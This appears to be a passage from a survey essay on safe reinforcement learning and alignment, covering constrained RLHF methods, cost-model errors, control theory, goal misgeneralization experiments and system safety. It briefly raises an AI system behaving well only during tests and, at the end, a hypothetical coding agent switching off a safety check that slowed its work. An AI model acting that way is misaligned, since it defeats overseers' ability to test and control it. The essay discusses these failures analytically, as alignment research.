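A limit on average cost works especially badly when the cost can be negative. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give the example of a model whose answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit, but the second answer is almost certainly harmful. They call this safety compensation.

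The cost model's scale makes this problem worse. Lowering an answer's cost from −5 to −15 makes little practical difference, since the chance of a harmful label was already below 1 per cent, but it offsets another answer with a cost of 10. In Safety Gym, by contrast, a perfectly safe episode has a cost of 0, so it can offset at most 25 unsafe steps elsewhere.

Peng and colleagues therefore replaced $C$ with $\max(C,0)$, so that safe answers count as zero and cannot offset unsafe ones. The average of this quantity is zero only if every answer is safe. The usual duality theorem did not apply, because it requires that the average can fall strictly below the limit, and this average cannot fall below zero. They instead used a penalty that never decreases during training. In practice they capped the penalty, so some unsafe answers remain.

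They compared their method, RePO, with Safe RLHF and SACPO, whose first author, Akifumi Wachi, also led the survey of constraint types. SACPO applies direct preference optimization (DPO) twice, once for safety and once for helpfulness. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of answers judged safe.

| Method | Alpaca-7B: cost model | Alpaca-7B: GPT-4 | Llama 3.2 3B: cost model | Llama 3.2 3B: GPT-4 |
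|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.0 | 23.7 | 41.6 | 22.0 |
| Safe RLHF | 90.6 | 51.2 | 76.7 | 45.9 |
| SACPO | 80.7 | 59.5 | 53.7 | 25.0 |
| RePO | 96.1 | 72.0 | 91.5 | 68.6 |

On Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF reached an average cost of −12.5, far below the limit of 0, but the same cost model still classified more than 9 per cent of its answers as unsafe. RePO produced fewer unsafe answers without reducing helpfulness.

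Simulated robots show the same weakness. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) examined standard algorithms that limit the average cost. On three navigation tasks, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrained the whole distribution of costs. If $Q_\pi(q)$ is the cost that a fraction $q$ of the model's answers do not exceed, and $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ is the same for the original model, they required

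$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\bigl(0,\ Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q)\bigr)\,dq \ \ge\ \kappa.$$

The weights $w(q)$ determine which part of the distribution matters. With equal weights, lower costs on most answers can still compensate for higher costs on the worst ones. Suppose the original model has a cost of 0 on nine answers in ten and 20 on the tenth, and training changes these to −12 and 40. The integral is $0.9 \times 12 = 10.8$, which satisfies the limit of $\kappa = 10$ used in the experiments, even though the worst answers have become worse. Putting all the weight on the worst tenth, as CVaR does, prevents this.

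The experiments give modest support for putting weight on the tail. The cost model classified 97 per cent of the CVaR version's answers as safe, compared with 93 per cent for Safe RLHF and 92 per cent for the version with equal weights. On adversarial prompts from another dataset, GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR version better than Safe RLHF in 28.6 per cent of comparisons and worse in 24.9 per cent, with ties in the rest. Results varied by several points between runs, so this difference may be due to chance.

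An average measured on a sample of prompts can also be wrong by chance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains a model with a deliberately pessimistic limit, then applies a statistical safety test to the finished model. The test follows a framework by Philip Thomas, who published a method in 2015 for evaluating new policies on previously collected data. Suppose the limit is 0 and a model's cost averages −1, with a standard deviation of 10. With 100 prompts, the 95 per cent upper bound on the average is about 0.6, so the model fails. With 1,000 prompts, the bound is about −0.5, so it passes. The guarantee still covers only the average cost on prompts like those in the test.

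### Simpler training and control during generation

Safe RLHF takes a lot of compute because it trains a reward model, a cost model and the language model. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives this as a reason to combine the multiplier with DPO. SACPO's results suggest that direct methods can be competitive but are less consistent. In GPT-4 evaluations, SACPO beat Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B, but on Llama it barely improved on the starting model.

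*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while it generates text. Control engineers have a stricter tool for intervening step by step, the control barrier function. This is a score $h$ that is positive in safe states and may fall by at most a fixed fraction at each step,

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \eta \le 1.$$

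If $h$ is 1 and $\eta$ is 0.2, a filter would block any token that brings $h$ below 0.8. As long as some token always passes, $h$ never becomes negative. For text, however, $h$ would have to be a learned score of an unfinished answer, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that score is.

Constraints are also being used in robotics again, through language models. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, describes SafeVLA, which trains such a model as a constrained MDP with a budget for each type of unsafe behaviour. An agent that uses software tools could have budgets for deleted files or unapproved purchases. But it may cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless, and Safe RLHF was designed for single answers, not long exchanges. Training on live systems would also bring back the problem of damage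 during learning.

### What developers disclose

No leading developer appears to have said publicly that it trains its production models with a learned penalty weight on harm or with CVaR. According to Dai and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic reported using safety-related prompts in RLHF, and the approach behind Meta's Llama 2 requires setting the weights between separate scores by hand. This is weak evidence about current practice, because companies publish few details of their training.

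Ordinary RLHF penalizes a model for drifting too far from its original version, and the weight of this penalty often works much like the multiplier. Chaudhary and colleagues used a 2019 rule that changes the weight by up to 2 per cent per update, raising it when the drift exceeds a target and lowering it when the drift is below. Moskovitz and colleagues observe that such a weight effectively acts as a Lagrange multiplier. It limits how much the model changes rather than how much harm it does.

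### When the cost model is wrong

A separate neural network predicts the cost of an answer, whereas a cost such as the number of lost packets can be measured directly. In the first round of Safe RLHF, the cost model's predictions matched people's safety labels on 95.6 per cent of test answers. The figure fell to 84.5 per cent in the second round, probably because the attacks had added harder prompts.

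Training can make such errors systematic. Suppose 53 per cent of a model's answers are harmful, and the cost model correctly classifies about 86 per cent of both harmful and harmless answers. If training removed every answer that the cost model rejects and changed nothing else, about 16 per cent of the remaining answers would be harmful, and the cost model would rate all of them safe. Dai and colleagues' final model did much better by human judgment, probably in part because they kept collecting labels on the model's latest answers and retraining the cost model.

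Peng and colleagues' table suggests what happens without such checks. On Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF raised the share of safe answers by 47 percentage points according to the cost model but by 27 points according to GPT-4. For RePO, the gains were 52 and 48 points. The larger gap for Safe RLHF shows that a good score from the cost model can overstate the improvement on other prompts. It does not prove that the model had learned to exploit the cost model, because the two evaluations used mostly different prompts.

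More labels would not remove every error because, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* points out, people sometimes choose answers that only appear to match what they want. A multiplier cannot correct for this and may make the problem worse. When a harmful answer gets a low cost, the measured average cost falls, the multiplier falls with it, and training puts more weight on the reward.

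## Did the older work address the same problem?

Researchers disagree about how much it matters that a Lagrange multiplier cannot correct a faulty cost function. Some think the older work addressed the same problem, because today's AI agents act step by step under uncertainty, much like a robot or a gas turbine's controller. Others think the problem is different, because the older methods start from a goal, a limit or a set of hazards that someone has already specified.

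### Old problems in new agents

*AI Agent Safety is a Reinforcement Learning Problem*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), makes the strongest claim of continuity. As in reinforcement learning, an agent built on a language model receives observations and feedback, and chooses actions whose consequences may come much later. The paper therefore treats the failures of deployed agents as instances of problems that reinforcement learning researchers formalized decades ago, and recommends using the field's tools to diagnose and fix them.

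The announcement for ICML's *The Second Workshop on Agents in the Wild* supports this claim, though probably unintentionally. It says that agents bring "fundamentally different" challenges from language models, and gives irreversible consequences as an example. These may be new for chatbots, but Moldovan and Abbeel precisely defined a safe return in 2012. Their definition carries over easily to these agents. An agent that tidies a folder should take only steps after which, with high probability, someone could still restore the files.

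However, describing a problem formally does not solve it. An MDP can represent almost any task that proceeds in steps, including one with a badly chosen reward. To use Moldovan and Abbeel's method, a developer needs a model of what each command does and a definition of what counts as getting back. Getting back is easy to define for a deleted file with a backup, but much harder for an email that a customer has already read. The workshop paper itself predicts that agents will expose gaps in the theory and benchmarks of reinforcement learning. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent failures, concludes that no single field can resolve the open problems, and lists cybersecurity, law and public policy among the fields needed.

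### Safety engineering and control theory

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see AI safety as part of a much larger tradition, the safety engineering of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants. They matched the four groups of terms in the 383 papers they reviewed to older concerns. Safe reinforcement learning corresponds to control theory, supervised learning to reliability engineering, adversarial attacks to cybersecurity, and the social concerns to the general aim of protecting people. They hope this view will attract researchers who want safe systems but are not motivated by arguments about human extinction.

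Shared aims are weak evidence of a shared problem, since nearly every engineer wants a system to behave predictably. In Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, the problems most specific to alignment received at most about a sixth of the 475 risk labels given to the papers. Undesirable behaviour, which includes agents that resist correction, received 20 labels, and lack of control enforcement, which includes goals that differ from people's preferences, received 57. Noise and outliers received 110. The share for alignment is low partly because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out the online forums where much of that work appears. Real-world testing, which is central to aircraft safety, was the main method of only seven papers.

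Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, makes a more technical proposal, that formal control theory should be central to alignment research. Perrier objects that many alignment results are observations about particular models and are hard to generalize or compare. The proposed remedy is a stack of ten layers, from computer hardware to society, which states what engineers can measure and adjust at each layer. A toy example links the training layer to the behaviour layer:

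$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t, \qquad y_t = c^\top w_t + v_t.$$

Here $w_t$ contains the network's weights, $u_t$ is the training update, $y_t$ is a score such as toxicity, $c$ is a known vector that converts weights into the score, and $\xi_t$ and $v_t$ are noise. The controller chooses updates that keep the score near a target.

Perrier suggests combining such a controller with a Kalman filter. This gives the LQG design, which Doyle proved in 1978 has no guaranteed margin for model error. Perrier responds to critics who call formal control infeasible that stochastic control can provide high-probability bounds instead of absolute guarantees. But a real network's toxicity is not a linear function of its weights, and a bound on the score does not cover harms that the score misses.

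In *At least it's an ethos?*, a post written for a graduate seminar, Recht (2026) uses Doyle's result to argue against relying too much on optimization. In Recht's account, AI researchers tend to build first, fix faults as they appear and expect more capable systems to be more robust, while control theorists want the mathematics first because failures in their field can be catastrophic. Recht finds both approaches unsatisfactory. Realistic problems are too hard to solve exactly, and the solution to the standard solvable problem becomes fragile once the controller has to rely on noisy measurements. Recht argues that "real robustness gets added in with engineering expertise rather than mathematical rigor", through years of simulation and pilot programmes. If that is right, alignment researchers have as much to learn from how control engineers test their systems as from control theory.

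### Correcting a system as it changes

Control engineers also have a simpler idea, which is to keep correcting a system while it runs. Some arguments in alignment are based on the assumption that developers must get an AI system's goals exactly right before it begins to improve itself, because small errors would grow. Suppose each round of improvement enlarges any deviation from the intended behaviour by 10 per cent. After 50 rounds, the deviation is 117 times as large. If developers instead test the system after every round and remove half the deviation, it shrinks by 45 per cent per round. Removing just over 9 per cent each time would be enough to stop the growth.

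This means the system doesn't have to start out perfect, but the correction fixes only deviations that the tests detect. A deviation that they miss, as OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy, would still grow 117-fold. Feedback also needs a target, so somebody still has to decide what the system should do. And a capable AI system might behave well only during tests, a problem that designers of thermostats and autopilots never faced.

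### Exploration in pursuit of a wrong goal

After OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019, alignment researchers, including one who had worked on it, argued online about what "safe exploration" should mean. One participant distinguished across-episode exploration from within-episode exploration. In across-episode exploration, the training algorithm has a robot try unusual actions to collect data for later episodes. In within-episode exploration, the policy itself explores, for example when a delivery robot looks around an unfamiliar building because this helps with the current delivery. This participant thought that research on safe exploration mostly tries to make across-episode exploration safer.

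The participant was more worried about a policy that has already learned the wrong goal. Suppose the person who receives the parcels always sat in Room 12 during training, and the robot learned to go to Room 12 instead of to the person. Exploring a new building would make it better at finding Room 12 but give it no reason to check whether the person has moved. Exploration improves its abilities without correcting its goal. A limit on collisions would not help, because the robot can reach the wrong room without hitting anything.

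Another participant replied that "safe exploration" already meant something in machine learning, namely that the agent makes no accidental mistakes, as judged by an engineer. That is a sensible requirement for a self-driving car that must learn without a collision. This participant considered the problem of wrong goals nearly unrelated and thought it should have a different name. An agent that was uncertain about its goal would also explore to learn what it is, although giving the agent the right uncertainty could be difficult.

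The researcher who had worked on Safety Gym expected that learning would eventually stop being divided into episodes, since people learn without them. The two sources of exploration would then merge. If a system keeps learning while in use, a policy with a wrong goal would help choose its own training data, so the dispute would no longer be mainly about words.

### Capable agents with the wrong goal

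The failure in the Room 12 example is goal misgeneralization, because the robot competently pursues a goal that only happened to match the intended one during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and went to the end. The reward had been correct throughout, giving 10 points for the coin and nothing for reaching the end.

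A later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), shows that the score can misleadingly suggest partial success. The trained agent got the coin in 59 per cent of the test levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.5 per cent. The trained agent probably picked up most of its coins because they lay in its path.

The learned goal can also be hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. The actor and critic in a single agent can even learn different goals. In CoinRun, the critic gave the highest value to standing at the end wall, but when the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor walked through it in all 114 cases.

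The older theory of dataset shift explains some of this. The rule for earning rewards stayed the same while the levels changed, so this was covariate shift. Importance weights could not have helped, because no training level had the coin in a different place. But the theory measures how much performance falls and does not distinguish an agent that no longer acts competently from one that competently does the wrong thing.

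Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, showed why the distinction matters. They trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which it could do by following an expert that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed the bot skilfully and kept losing points, even though it could observe the losses and would have scored about zero by doing nothing.

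Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model without any reinforcement learning. They gave the model ten example arithmetic dialogues, each with two unknown values to ask for. When they then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering.

More varied training often helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Developers had long used broader data against dataset shift, even if this kind of failure was unfamiliar. But the remedy requires somebody to notice that the coin is always at the end, and a designer may not think of every such coincidence.

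### A criterion from 1951

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, applied an older decision rule that can find these coincidences automatically. They trace the rule to a 1951 work by Savage. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is the return it gives up compared with the best policy for that level,

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

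Minimax regret looks for the policy whose expected regret stays lowest when an adversary chooses the levels.

A near-optimal ordinary average over training levels is not enough to ensure good performance in use. If returns lie between 0 and 1, and the coin is away from the end in 1 per cent of training levels, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.02 of the optimum may therefore produce this agent. In use, the coin could be away from the end in every level, and the agent could then lose nearly all of the available return.

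Minimax regret rules this out. If the agent can see the whole level, a single policy can be optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most 0.02 is therefore within 0.02 of the optimum for any mix of levels.

Planning for the lowest return, as in Heger's worst-case criterion, does not have the same effect. In a maze where no path leads to the reward, every policy earns zero. An adversary that minimizes return can keep choosing this maze, from which the agent learns nothing about its goal. Regret in this maze is also zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret has no reason to choose it.

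In one set of mazes, the reward was a piece of cheese, usually in a corner. After ordinary training, agents went to the corner unless about 10 per cent of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. Training that favoured high-regret levels worked when 1 per cent did. On a harder task with keys and chests, however, the best possible return was difficult to estimate from experience, and one of the regret-based methods did worse than ordinary training.

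The theorem also assumes that the agent can train on the levels where the two goals diverge, and that the reward is reliable there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers may get the reward wrong in such rare cases. The old criterion can therefore help when an agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward, but it cannot fix a wrong reward.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) studies another approach in CoinRun, letting the agent ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations. García and Fernández's PI-SRL had similarly handed control to a baseline in unknown states. The resemblance is not evidence of influence, because handing over control when in doubt is an obvious idea.

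### Inferring the goal from behaviour

Most of the older work took the objective as given, but one line of research, inverse reinforcement learning, treated it as unknown. Researchers use it to infer a reward that would explain someone's observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for this in 2000, well over a decade before the alignment turn.

Researchers in this field also knew that the same behaviour is often consistent with more than one reward. Langosco and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis by Amin and Singh that gives two reasons for this. Some rewards are equivalent in every situation, such as the same reward in different units. Others lead to the same actions in every situation observed so far but to different actions elsewhere, which is the ambiguity behind goal misgeneralization.

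In the earlier staircase example, suppose a person always carries parcels by the long route, and the chance of a fall on the short route is one in a hundred. An observer can conclude only that the person's penalty for a fall is at least 910 points. A robot that infers a penalty of 1,000 and one that infers a million will both take the long route. In a drier building, where the chance of a fall is one in a thousand, the long route is worth taking only if the penalty is at least 9,910 points, so the robot that inferred 1,000 takes the short route past the stairs.

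Inverse reinforcement learning did not solve the alignment problem. It usually assumes that the person it learns from acts almost optimally, and even a correctly inferred reward does not ensure that a network trained on it learns the intended goal. But alignment researchers clearly built on this work. Russell and Abbeel, who both worked on the older methods, helped write "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning".

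### Organizations and context

Dobbe (2025) argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that safety belongs to the whole arrangement of software, people, procedures and organizations, so nobody can establish it by examining a model alone. This objection applies to both literatures. Dobbe works in system safety, a discipline that has studied accidents in software-based systems for decades and whose best-known pioneer is Nancy Leveson. Dobbe's earlier chapter, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI.

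Reliability and safety are different. A facial recognition program can work perfectly and still help its owner persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots have live measurements and training for sudden changes. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, and that simpler models are often better where lives are at stake.

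*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) applied similar criticism to the field's founding paper, by Amodei and colleagues (2016). It took three of that paper's five problems, found a real case that fitted each definition, and looked for difficulties that the definitions did not address. Amodei and colleagues had defined accidents in terms of the designer's intentions and steps in the technical design process, which largely excludes harm that a designer foresaw and accepted, and mistakes by whoever bought and operated the system.

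Most of the older work is open to the same criticism, since a constrained MDP does not represent who sets the limit or who bears the consequences. The criticism applies less to Sculley and colleagues, who described engineers under deadline pressure and teams that relied on one another's models without telling each other.

Research on models is still needed alongside study of the whole system. No operator or procedure caused the agent in CoinRun to run past the coin. The developer of a general-purpose model also cannot examine every setting in which customers will use it. Dobbe treats this as a reason to avoid such models in critical work, but that advice offers little to organizations that already depend on them. Some research agendas now cover both. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has sections on defining a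 system's purpose, building it and verifying that it works as specified, and a separate section on system safety assessment.

### A fault in a coding agent

A bug that Anthropic reported in 2026, which made Claude Code keep losing its earlier reasoning, provides a small test of these claims. In reinforcement learning terms, the Markov assumption failed because the agent's state no longer contained everything relevant from the past. That description is accurate, but it would not have led anyone to the bug, and a cost limit or a robust policy would not have prevented it. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the agent was pursuing a wrong goal either.

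The system view fits this case best. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), an empirical study of agent software, found that failures frequently arise where a language model connects to ordinary program code, and then spread as the agent continues its task. It recommends systematic checks on the information an agent carries from step to step. At Anthropic, the organization also contributed to the failure, because its code reviews had missed the bug.

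A constrained MDP might suit another kind of fault, such as a coding agent switching off a safety check because the check slowed its work. A developer who anticipated this could include the action as a cost. The developer would still need to find out whether the agent had learned to respect safety checks in general or only to avoid the actions with assigned costs.
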